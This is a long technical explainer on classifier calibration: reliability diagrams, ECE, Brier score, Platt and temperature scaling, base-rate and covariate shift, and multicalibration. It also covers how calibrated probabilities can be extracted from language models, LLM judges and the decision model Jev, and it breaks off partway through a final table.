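# Calibration of classifiers on the questions they face, and when LLM judge scores can support decisions

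## What a calibrated score is, and how language models produce scores

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might mark an email as spam or not spam, or file a support ticket under billing, technical or other. A probabilistic classifier also gives each class a probability, and those probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the classes turn up: of all the emails that get an 80% chance of being spam, about 80% are spam. Write Y = 1 for an email that is spam and Y = 0 for one that is not. Calibration then means that, for every score p the classifier returns,

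P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p.

In words: among the cases with a score of p, the share with Y = 1 is p.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by the stated chance of rain. Forecasters put the chance at 40 to 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them (53%), so these forecasts were a little low. We can judge a 45% forecast only by how often it rains across many days with that forecast. The probability in the formula is likewise taken over a whole population of inputs, so a classifier can be calibrated on one set of questions and far off on another.

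A calibrated score supports decisions that a label alone does not. *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a brief from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a doctor with scans from two patients, one with a 0.1% chance of disease and the other with a 30% chance. A classifier that returns only the more likely class would call both healthy, but the doctor would probably order more tests for the second patient.

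With three or more classes, the word "calibrated" covers several requirements, and people often mean the weakest. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) consider only the class with the highest probability and require that answers given with confidence p are right a share p of the time. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and distinguish it from classwise calibration, where the probability of every class has to match that class's frequency. Suppose the ticket classifier gives 0.8 to "billing" on 100 tickets and is right on 90, then gives 0.8 to "technical" on another 100 and is right on 70. Its top answers at 0.8 are right on 160 of 200 tickets, or 80%, but 0.8 is too low for the billing tickets and too high for the technical ones.

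### A worked example

Suppose a classifier answers twenty yes/no questions and gives each answer a confidence of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Someone then checks the answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 too low |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 too high |

Thirteen of the twenty answers are right, so accuracy is 65%, while the average confidence is 75%. A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis, the share of right answers on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The point for 0.5 is slightly above the diagonal, so the classifier is underconfident there. The point for 0.7 is slightly below the diagonal and the point for 0.9 is well below it, so the classifier is overconfident at both. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram doesn't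 show how many answers each point represents, so people often print a histogram next to it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each confidence bin by its number of answers:

ECE = (5/20) × 0.10 + (5/20) × 0.10 + (10/20) × 0.20 = 0.15.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Merging the rows for 0.5 and 0.7 gives a bin of ten answers with an average confidence of 0.60, six of them correct. The gap in that bin is zero, so ECE drops to 0.10 although no answer has changed. Twenty answers are also far too few to support firm conclusions about calibration. Even if the classifier's answers at 0.9 were correct 90% of the time in the long run, a batch of ten would contain seven or fewer correct answers about 7% of the time.

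The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bins. A right answer at 0.9 confidence has a squared difference of 0.01, and a wrong one has 0.81. The average over the twenty answers is 0.25, the same as if every answer had been given a confidence of 0.5. (Brier's original version sums the squares over all classes, so on yes/no questions it is twice the figure here.) The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

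Silva Filho and colleagues show how such scores split into two parts. Calibration loss comes from the gaps in the table, and refinement loss comes from giving the same score to cases that turn out differently. In the example, these are 0.025 and 0.225, so closing every gap would lower the Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.225. Because the Brier score includes both losses, *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, warns that a lower score need not mean better calibration.

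### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores rank right cases above wrong ones, or spam above ordinary mail. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms as the cutoff moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The scores for the twenty answers above give about 0.55.

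Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Here are two classifiers that score the same twenty emails, six of which are spam.

| Scores for "spam" | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 for every email | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.55 for the six spam emails, 0.45 for the rest | 0.45 | 1 | 0.20 |

The constant forecast at the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but a mail filter can't use it to sort mail because every message gets the same score. The other classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated, yet a cutoff at 0.5 sorts every message correctly. The two have nearly equal Brier scores.

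The second classifier's fault is also easier to repair than the constant forecast's. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. Changing 0.55 to 1 and 0.45 to 0 makes the second classifier perfect. Rescaling cannot help the constant forecast distinguish between cases, because they would all still get the same score.

The same thing happens with real data. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular datasets, including a dummy that always returned the overall class shares. The dummy had the best average rank, 3.16, on a metric related to ECE, but ranked near the bottom on log loss. A low ECE reported without AUC or accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is good.

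### Mapping raw scores to probabilities

Recalibration means fitting a function that converts raw scores to probabilities, using examples with known answers. These examples must be separate from the classifier's training data, because the classifier does better on that data than on new examples. The common methods work on raw scores or on logits. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). In a neural network, logits are the raw outputs that the final step converts into probabilities.

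Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, σ(az + b), where z is the logit and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameter a stretches or squeezes the logits, and b shifts them all up or down. Fitting finds the pair that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled examples. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that if z is a probability instead of a logit, no choice of a and b leaves the scores unchanged, so the fit will spoil scores that were already calibrated.

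Temperature scaling keeps only the stretching. It divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before they are converted into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split, and a T below 1 pushes them to the extremes. The top answer doesn't change, so accuracy doesn't either. With T = 2, the confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in the worked example become 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, and ECE falls from 0.15 to about 0.05. About half of the remaining error comes from the lowest row, and no temperature can remove it, because a score of 0.5 on a yes/no question stays at 0.5 whatever T is. The shift b in Platt scaling could move that score. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective. It cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes.

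Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It fits the step function with the smallest squared error against the outcomes, requiring only that the function never decrease as the raw score rises. It can therefore correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but it overfits small samples. According to the scikit-learn guide, it should match or beat Platt scaling only above roughly 1,000 examples. It also gives some different raw scores the same value, which can change AUC slightly. On the twenty answers above, it would return 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Its ECE on those answers would be zero, but because the same answers were used to fit it, that result would not show how well calibrated it is on new ones.

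None of these methods is sure to help. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark, Platt scaling improved log loss in 49.8% of cases, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Strong models such as CatBoost, which is based on decision trees, often did better without recalibration. Part of the damage may have come from recalibration using labelled examples that would otherwise have trained the models.

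### Four ways to get a score from a language model

A large language model (LLM) continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This is different from the probability that the text is a correct answer. Using the model as a classifier requires extracting a score from it, usually in one of four ways.

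A label readout takes the token probabilities of the allowed answers. The prompt lists the options, say A and B, and the user looks at the probabilities for the next token. Suppose A has 0.48, B has 0.12, and the other 0.40 is spread over tokens such as "The" that are not allowed answers. The user drops the 0.40 and divides by the remaining 0.60, which gives 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. Providers of closed models may limit or withhold these probabilities. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), which tested models on the data of seven political science studies, reports that OpenAI returns at most the five most probable tokens at each position for its model GPT-6 Luna, so some levels on a nine-point scale receive no probability. OpenAI returns no token probabilities when the model reasons before it answers, and Anthropic never returns them. With an open-weight model, anyone can compute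 the whole distribution. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes that the wording and order of the options also bias label readouts.

Stated confidence is a figure that the model writes out, such as "90%", so any model that writes text can provide it. In a typical set-up, *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) prompted each of four general-purpose models for four probabilities at each decision point, one per possible action. The researchers divided the four numbers by their sum and took the highest as the model's choice. Because the model generates the stated figure as text, the figure may not match the token probabilities behind the answer.

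Measuring agreement across repeated samples takes only time and money. The user asks the model the same question ten times, with the randomness in its output left on, and counts how often it gives each answer. Eight answers of "yes" give "yes" a score of 0.8. Ten samples allow only steps of 0.1, and they measure how consistent the model's answers are, so a mistake it makes all ten times gets a score of 1.

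The last source is a grade, such as 7 out of 10 for an essay or a piece of code. Turning a grade of 7 into a probability requires labelled cases, which show what share of the outputs graded 7 were good. That share need not be 70%.

### LLM judges and decision models

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, usually from another model. In the simplest format, the judge returns pass or fail. This verdict comes without a probability, but a label readout can supply one from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. A scale from 1 to 10 allows finer distinctions, but the difference between a 6 and a 7 is unclear unless the prompt defines it.

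A pairwise judge sees two outputs and picks the better one, so it needs no rating scale. To turn many such picks into a score for each item, researchers fit a model like Bradley–Terry, which gives every item a strength and calculates the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their strengths. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that this takes about 20 times as many calls as rating each text once. The resulting probabilities are also only relative, so a 70% chance that one output beats another doesn't show whether either is acceptable. In all three formats, the judge replaces a person who would have reviewed the output, and judges differ systematically from human raters.

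A decision model returns probabilities over answer options that the caller sets, and it writes no text. The company TypeSafe released the first model sold under that description, Jev, on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe's own term is "System One model", but the programmer Simon Willison and others found "decision model" the better name. A request to Jev contains a "state", which is the text to judge, and one or more questions about it. There are three question types:

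- Noul, for yes/no questions, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The name is short for Bernoulli, as Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, explains.
- Choice takes a list of options and returns a probability for each.
- Score takes two to ten ordered levels, each with a description in words. It returns a probability for each level and their weighted average. If levels worth 1, 2 and 3 get 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 2.5.

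TypeSafe has not made public how Jev arrives at its probabilities. It calls the training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has published neither the architecture nor the training data. In *Typed Decision Models*, a review of 28 papers from the first days after the release, Tang and Zheng (2026) name label readouts as the interface's closest predecessor. They say decision models differ in that the caller can declare new options with every request, the model is meant to answer many separate questions about one state in a single pass, and the probabilities are themselves the product. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) lists four open imitations that are plain label readouts, taking their probabilities directly from the logits of the answer letters.

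A Choice answer also carries a field named "confidence", which is easy to misread. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula. With K options and a top probability of p,

confidence = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

The confidence field is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. A top probability of 0.70 gives a confidence of 0.60 with four options and 0.40 with two. If Jev's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, its four-option answers with a confidence of 0.60 would be right 70% of the time, and an audit that treated the field as a probability would wrongly find underconfidence. Score questions also have a confidence field, but it uses a different formula. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes this field as a measure of how widely the probabilities spread over the levels.

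Programs already use such scores to approve, route and rank. In *Jev in the Wild*, Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) found 2,170 public software projects that used Jev a week after its release. Of these, 82 used it for review and approval, 132 used it to route requests to models and tools, and 52% used it to score or rank things.

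## Why calibration depends on the questions asked

A company that uses a model's score to approve refunds needs that score to be calibrated on the messages its customers send, but the model's developer has usually measured calibration on other messages. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, warns that a classifier is unlikely to stay well calibrated across different distributions.

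A classifier's question distribution is the mix of inputs, question wordings, answer options and base rates it meets in a given use. A base rate is the share of all cases that belong to a class, such as the share of emails that are spam. Whether a classifier stays calibrated on a new question distribution depends on what changed and on whether its scores were right for each input or only on average.

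### Calibration on every mix of inputs

Suppose a classifier answers a single yes/no question, whether a customer is entitled to a refund, and gives each message x a score s(x). The true rate r(x) = P(Y = 1 | x) is the share of times that exactly this message arrives in which the customer is entitled to the refund. Suppose also that r stays fixed and only how often each message arrives changes.

The classifier is calibrated on every such mix if and only if s(x) = r(x) for every x.

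To prove this, suppose first that the classifier is calibrated on every mix. For any message x, one possible mix contains only x, repeated. Every case in that mix has the score s(x), and a share r(x) of the cases have Y = 1, so calibration requires s(x) = r(x).

For the converse, suppose s(x) = r(x) for every x. Every message with a score of p then has a true rate of p, so the average rate among these messages is p in any mix.

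No company receives the same message all day, but much smaller changes also break calibration. Suppose the cases with a score of p are calibrated on today's mix, although one message x among them has a true rate different from p. If x becomes more common, so that the extra copies make up a share ε of the cases with that score, the rate among them becomes

(1 − ε)p + εr(x),

which is no longer p. The error is ε times the distance between r(x) and p, so a small change in the mix does little damage.

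The result also holds approximately. If every score is within d of the true rate for its input, ECE is at most d on every mix, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest error. A classifier that is nearly right about each input therefore stays nearly calibrated when the mix of inputs changes. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) makes a similar point about training: a model that learned the true relationship between inputs and answers would be calibrated on both the old and new inputs.

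### Different inputs with the same score

Most classifiers are calibrated only in a weaker sense, if at all. A classifier calibrated in this sense gives the same score to inputs with different true rates, and its errors cancel when averaged over those inputs.

Suppose the refund classifier gives a score of 0.7 to two types of message. Customers who report damaged goods are entitled to a refund 90% of the time, and customers who report a late delivery 50% of the time. Among all messages with that score, the percentage from customers entitled to a refund depends on how common each type is.

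| Damage messages | Delay messages | True rate at a score of 0.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 | none |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 | 0.16 too low |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54 | 0.16 too high |

The classifier and the true rate of each message are the same in every row. The score is perfectly calibrated in the first inbox and 16 percentage points off in the other two. No function of the score can be calibrated in all three. For example, recalibrating for the second inbox would change 0.7 to 0.86, which would be 32 percentage points too high in the third.

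Some changes in the mix of questions do not harm calibration. If a shop suddenly gets many more questions about opening hours, and these all score close to zero, the messages at 0.7 may still be half damage and half delay. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proves that if only the input mix changes, the share of correct answers at a given score stays the same exactly when the average true rate among the inputs with that score stays the same. A classifier with imperfect scores can therefore stay calibrated after a particular change, but predicting this requires knowing which inputs share a score.

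Even in the first inbox, calibration helps with some purposes more than others. If the company approves every message that scores 0.7, it can correctly expect 30 of every 100 approvals to be mistakes. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a blog post from the machine learning conference ICLR, endorses this use. According to the post, a calibrated model gives reliable estimates of average loss but may still be a poor guide to single cases. In this inbox, half of the approved delay messages are mistakes. A classifier that scored damage messages 0.9 and delay messages 0.5 would also be calibrated here, and the company could use it to approve only the damage messages, with 10 mistakes in every 100 approvals.

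### Changes in inputs, base rates and labels

In the refund example, only the mix of inputs changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. Two other kinds of change alter the true rates, and each kind needs a different correction.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What can restore calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Input mix (covariate shift) | P(Y \| x), the chance of each answer given the input | Reweighting old labelled examples to match the new mix |
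| Base rate (label shift) | P(x \| Y), what the inputs in each class look like | Multiplying the odds by a constant |
| Meaning of the label (a form of concept shift) | Perhaps only the inputs | New labels, or a model that receives the new rule |

**Input mix.** Old labelled examples remain usable if someone knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Suppose the refund company has 100 labelled damage messages, of which 90 are entitled, and 100 labelled delay messages, of which 50 are entitled. To match an inbox with 90% damage messages, it gives each damage message a weight of 1.8 and each delay message a weight of 0.2. The weighted count of entitled customers is 162 + 10 = 172 out of 200, or 0.86, as in the table above.

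In practice, the weights are rarely known. Moreo describes methods that train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derive the weights from its output. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that reweighting gives calibrated scores in the limit of large samples when the weights are known or can be estimated well. It calls the problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and could be anything.

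**Base rate.** Suppose a developer calibrates a spam filter on a test set in which half of the emails are spam, and an office then installs it on mail that is 5% spam. What does a score of 0.8 mean there? Odds make this easy to work out. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Writing π for the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

odds of spam at a given score = [P(score | spam) / P(score | not spam)] × [π / (1 − π)].

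If spam at the office looks like spam in the test set, and ordinary mail looks like ordinary mail, the first bracket is the same in both places. Only the base rate π changes, to π′, so

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

The base-rate odds were 1 in the test set and are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, at the office. The odds at a score of 0.8 therefore fall from 4 to 4/19, which corresponds to a probability of 4/23, or about 0.17.

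Counting emails gives the same figure. If 40% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail get a score of 0.8, then in a test set of 1,000 emails, half of them spam, 200 spam and 50 ordinary emails get that score. The share that is spam is 200/250, or 0.8. Among 1,000 office emails, 5% of them spam, 20 spam and 95 ordinary emails get that score, so the share is 20/115, or about 0.17. An office that deleted every email scored 0.8 would lose almost five ordinary emails for each piece of spam it removed.

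The correction subtracts 2.94 from every score on the logit scale, which is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −2.94. If each class looks the same as before, AUC is the same at the office as on the test set, so a good AUC there would not show that the probabilities are far too high.

Here the true rates changed too. An email with a given text is less likely to be spam at the office than in the test set. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) stresses that even the best possible classifier for the old data needs this correction. In its example with a simple linear classifier, the uncorrected probabilities were visibly off the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Correcting them with estimated base rates worked almost as well as using the true ones.

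The correction requires scores that were calibrated at the old base rate, so *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) combines a recalibration map from the old data with a separate correction for the shift. The correction also requires P(x | Y) to stay fixed. Moreo's example is a classifier that reads lung X-rays when a pandemic makes a viral pneumonia more common. The odds correction applies if the new patients' lungs look like those of earlier patients with the disease, but not if the pandemic brings many milder cases. Finally, the correction needs the new base rate, which a 2002 method described by Moreo estimates without new labels. The method corrects the scores for a guessed base rate, uses the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

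You can't tell from a change in the base rate alone which repair is right. Between the first two refund inboxes, the share of entitled customers rose from 70% to 86% only because damage messages became more common. A classifier that scored damage messages 0.9 and the other type 0.5 would be calibrated in both inboxes and need no correction. Applying the odds formula would change those scores to 0.96 and 0.72, making the classifier overconfident on both types.

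**Meaning of the label.** One shop refunds every late delivery, and another refunds only those more than two weeks late. A customer who writes that a parcel is five days late is owed a refund only at the first shop. A classifier that sees only the message gives it the same score at both shops, and neither reweighting nor the odds formula can correct this. Recalibration may not help much either, because it applies an increasing function to the score, which keeps messages in the same order, and the second shop's rule can change which of two messages should score higher.

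Something similar happens when the rule is the same but the input omits a relevant fact. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) identifies missing variables as a common reason why P(Y | x) differs between datasets, and points out that no single predictor is then the best for all of them. If the two shops include their refund policies in x, their inputs differ, and one classifier could in principle answer both correctly. Rewording a question or adding an option such as "none of these" can also change which answer is right, so a calibration result for the old version may not apply to the new one.

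### Calibration within subgroups

On the 50/50 refund inbox, the ECE is zero when all messages are pooled. Checked separately, the damage messages and the delay messages each have an ECE of 0.20. The errors have opposite signs, so they cancel in the pool.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stricter requirement called multicalibration. It starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap. For each group and each score v, the average true rate among the group's members with that score must lie within a small tolerance α of v. (Their formal version exempts a small fraction of each group, because some scores occur too rarely to check.)

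Multicalibration was motivated by fairness. A lender could give every member of a poor community the same low score, equal to the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would refuse everyone in it, including members who were very likely to repay. Multicalibration rules this out if those members form one of the groups for which it requires calibration.

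Requiring calibration on every possible group would demand perfect predictions because, as in the proof above, a group can consist of one input. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore use groups that a simple computation can pick out from the data, such as all people who meet four given conditions. They prove that an algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor from labelled examples by repeatedly correcting predictions. They also prove that the algorithm can start from any existing predictor without making it less accurate. A predictor that returns the true rates is multicalibrated for every collection of groups.

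Multicalibration also protects against some changes in the input mix. If damage messages and delay messages are each calibrated at every score, the inbox stays calibrated whatever their proportions, because both groups have the same true rate at each score. More generally, according to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), the guarantee extends to a new mix if the functions used to define the groups can closely approximate the ratio between the new and old frequencies of each input. Changes within a group can still break calibration. For example, if delay messages cover domestic and foreign parcels with different true rates, a rise in foreign orders can make a score inaccurate even if it was calibrated for delay messages overall.

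Checking many groups takes many labels. With 100 labelled cases and a true rate of 0.7, the observed share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is only just distinguishable from chance. Checking 20 separate groups at five score levels, with 100 cases each, would take 10,000 labels. Even then, about five of the 100 comparisons would look wrong by chance at the usual 5% significance level. According to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), full multicalibration is practically infeasible with more than a few answer classes. A Jev Choice question can have up to 255 options, according to Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. Auditors realistically have to choose a few groups in advance, picking those whose true rates probably differ or whose proportions are likely to change.

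### The dispute over Jev's probabilities

TypeSafe sells Jev to users whose data it has never seen, and it promises them calibration. In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Almeida (2026) writes that "All answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores." Almeida attributes this to the training method, which aims for "epistemically honest probabilities on System One tasks". The term "System One tasks" covers a very wide range of questions and doesn't specify their mix.

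In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) objected on 23 September that Jev's probabilities can't be calibrated for people without training data, because it works without that data. Molas still considers Jev a useful classifier for them. Calibration depends on both the model and the data distribution. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev returns the same probability to both for the same email and prompt, so its probabilities may be calibrated for one company and not for the other.

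The premises are correct, but returning the same probability to both companies is a mistake only if the right probabilities differ or Jev's scores are right only on average.

The right probabilities often differ because the email doesn't contain all the relevant facts. Suppose half of one company's mail is spam and 5% of the other's, but spam looks the same at both companies, and so does legitimate mail. An email with a 0.8 probability of being spam at the first company has a 0.17 probability at the second. Any single number Jev returns will be off by at least 0.31 for one of them. Training can't remove this error if the model receives only the email and the question.

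Even when the true rates are the same at both companies, Jev may give one score to several types of email, as in the refund example. Its scores could then be calibrated on TypeSafe's data but wrong for a company that receives those types in different proportions. Molas's example assumes that both companies define spam the same way. If they don't, the case against a single probability is stronger.

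Users can partly overcome the lack of context. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds "given the right context", and the model's "state" can hold named values as well as plain text, as Willison describes. A company could therefore include its definition of spam and the usual share of spam in its mail. The two companies would then no longer be sending the same input, but only a test can show whether Jev would adjust its probabilities by the right amount.

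Molas's argument fails for questions where the input determines the probability. If the state describes a bag with three red balls and seven white ones, the chance of drawing a red ball is 0.3 for every user. A model that gets this and other such questions right is calibrated on any mix of them without seeing anyone's data. The same holds for many ordinary questions whose answers are close to certain, such as whether a clear paragraph is in French. In both cases, the model still has to return the right probability. Molas cites social media posts in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads, and rightly treats this as worse than a shift in the data, since the prompt contained the correct probability. This is evidence that Jev can get such questions wrong, but not that a model needs the user's data to get them right. In a larger test, Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't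 know", but doesn't say it*, found that Jev's yes/no answers came fairly close to known probabilities and its Choice answers did not.

"Can't be calibrated" is therefore too strong as a general statement, and Molas writes more carefully in the text that the claim "can't hold in general". Jev may well be calibrated on a given company's mail, either because it is nearly right about each email or because its errors cancel. Deußer and colleagues found its Choice probabilities well calibrated on public datasets, while Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, concluded that calibration depends on the task. But TypeSafe can't promise calibration in advance for every user, and a user can't infer it from someone else's test.

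The launch post also contains a much weaker promise. In a table comparing Jev with existing language models, Almeida writes, "Calibrated: higher confidence means higher accuracy." This describes discrimination, which a classifier can have even if all its probabilities are far off. Molas does not dispute the weaker promise and advises people to treat Jev's outputs as scores that rank examples well.

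Even the weaker property, that higher scores go with higher true rates, depends on the mix of questions. In the refund inbox with 90% delay messages, 54% of the cases that score 0.7 are entitled to a refund. If another type of message scores 0.6 and 60% of those messages are entitled to a refund, the higher score goes with the lower rate. The order was right in the inbox with equal numbers of damage and delay messages.

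For users who need actual probabilities, Molas recommends fitting Platt scaling on a few hundred of their own labelled examples. This can correct for a different base rate and for many consistent distortions, and the fit should hold while the user's question distribution stays roughly the same. Platt scaling can't separate inputs that share a score, so the refund company would do better to add a second question to each request, asking whether the message is about damage or delay, and fit a separate correction for each answer. If Jev can identify the type reliably, the scores would move to about 0.9 for damage messages and about 0.5 for delay messages, and a change in the proportions of the two types would no longer matter.

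## Token probabilities and the probability that an answer is right

A label readout turns a language model's token probabilities into class probabilities. Whether these can match the true rates depends on how the model was trained. Training on ordinary text fits the token probabilities to how often writers continue a passage in a given way, while training on questions with known answers can fit them to how often an answer is right.

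### What next-token training fits

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The loss at each position is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 1,000 times in the text, followed 900 times by "Canberra", 60 times by "Sydney" and 40 times by "a". If the model gives these continuations probabilities c, s and a, its total loss on the 1,000 passages is

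−900 log c − 60 log s − 40 log a.

The loss is smallest when c = 0.90, s = 0.06 and a = 0.04, which are the shares in the text. Most long passages occur only once, so the model has to estimate the shares from similar passages, but its target is still those shares.

None of these numbers is the probability that an answer is right. The 0.06 for "Sydney" reflects how often people make that mistake. The 0.04 for "a" comes from sentences such as "The capital of Australia is a planned city", which are true and don't conflict with the answer "Canberra". People also tend not to write down what everyone knows. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites evidence that language models describe bananas as green too often, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

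Token probabilities would match the frequencies of events if the training text were a complete and honest record of them, such as a log of every toss of a coin. Text that consists of predictions gives different probabilities. Suppose 1,000 people know that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and each writes down a best guess for the next toss. They all write "heads", so a model trained on their guesses would learn to give "heads" a probability close to 1 rather than 0.7.

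### Training on outcomes

A developer who has questions with known answers can train the probabilities against those answers. Take a yes/no question to which the answer is "yes" at a true rate r, and let p be the probability the model gives to "yes". The expected Brier score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p = r, so the model gets the best expected score by returning the true rate. The same holds for log loss, whose expected value is −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is −r/p + (1 − r)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = r.

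A reward for right answers has a different optimum. If the model answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, its expected share of right answers is rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). For any r above 0.5, this share rises with p, so the optimum is p = 1. The three objectives compare as follows when r = 0.7.

| Probability of "yes" | Expected accuracy of a sampled answer | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
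|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

Both scoring rules are best at 0.7, while accuracy is best at 1.

A scoring rule rewards the true rate only on the questions used in training. In the refund example, a model that can't tell damage messages from delay messages scores best by giving both their average rate in the training data, which will be wrong wherever the mix of the two differs. The loss doesn't directly constrain the probabilities for questions unlike any in training. A large model can also memorize the training answers and give each a probability near 1, which makes the training loss tiny and leaves the model overconfident on new questions.

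Next-token training and outcome training can use the same loss function. When an exam question is followed by the letter from its answer key, the next-token loss on that letter is log loss on a question with a known answer. Supervised fine-tuning on labelled questions, in which developers continue training a pretrained model on examples of the right output, uses this loss throughout. The two kinds of training differ in whether the next token is what somebody happened to write or what turned out to be right.

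### The probability of giving an answer and the confidence in it

Suppose a model has good reason to be 70% confident that a customer is entitled to a refund, and it must answer "yes" or "no". By the table above, the most accurate policy is to answer "yes" every time. The model should then generate "yes" with probability 1, even though its confidence that "yes" is right should still be 70%.

Wagner and Abend argue on these grounds that the two quantities aren't supposed to agree. In one example, a model answers a question about a man's date of birth with "March 22, 1958", and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should give this date every time, however much they doubt it. Many studies compare generation probabilities with accuracy and report overconfidence. Wagner and Abend call this a "category error", because a model trained to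 answer well should concentrate its probability on its best guess.

They argue that a generation probability equals the probability of an event if the model's own estimate is correct and the model chooses its answers at random in proportion to that estimate. Rewards for accuracy work against the second condition. They therefore recommend asking the model to write out a probability, since "70%" is then the accurate answer.

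The argument gives a good reason not to assume that token probabilities are calibrated, but it does not show that they can't be. A model trained with log loss on right answers gets a lower expected loss by assigning 0.7 rather than 1 to an answer that is right 70% of the time, and Wagner and Abend make an exception for models trained specifically as probability estimators. A calibrated readout also doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The conflict in the table arises because the model samples its answer. A program that reads 0.7 for "yes" and always acts on the more probable option is also right 70% of the time.

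Pretraining doesn't necessarily calibrate stated confidence either, because it fits a figure such as "70%" to how often writers use that figure in similar passages. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though they cite work in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, a 2025 study found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often state confidence above 85% even when their answers are wrong.

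### What a label readout leaves out

Suppose the prompt asks whether a customer is entitled to a refund, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "No" 0.10 and all other tokens together 0.60. The label readout drops the 0.60 and returns 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for "Yes".

How much this distorts the result depends on what made up the 0.60. Suppose it included 0.05 for lowercase "yes", 0.15 for lowercase "no", and 0.40 for words such as "The" that begin a full sentence. Suppose also that a quarter of those sentences would mean yes and the rest no.

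| What counts as an answer | Yes | No | Rescaled "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
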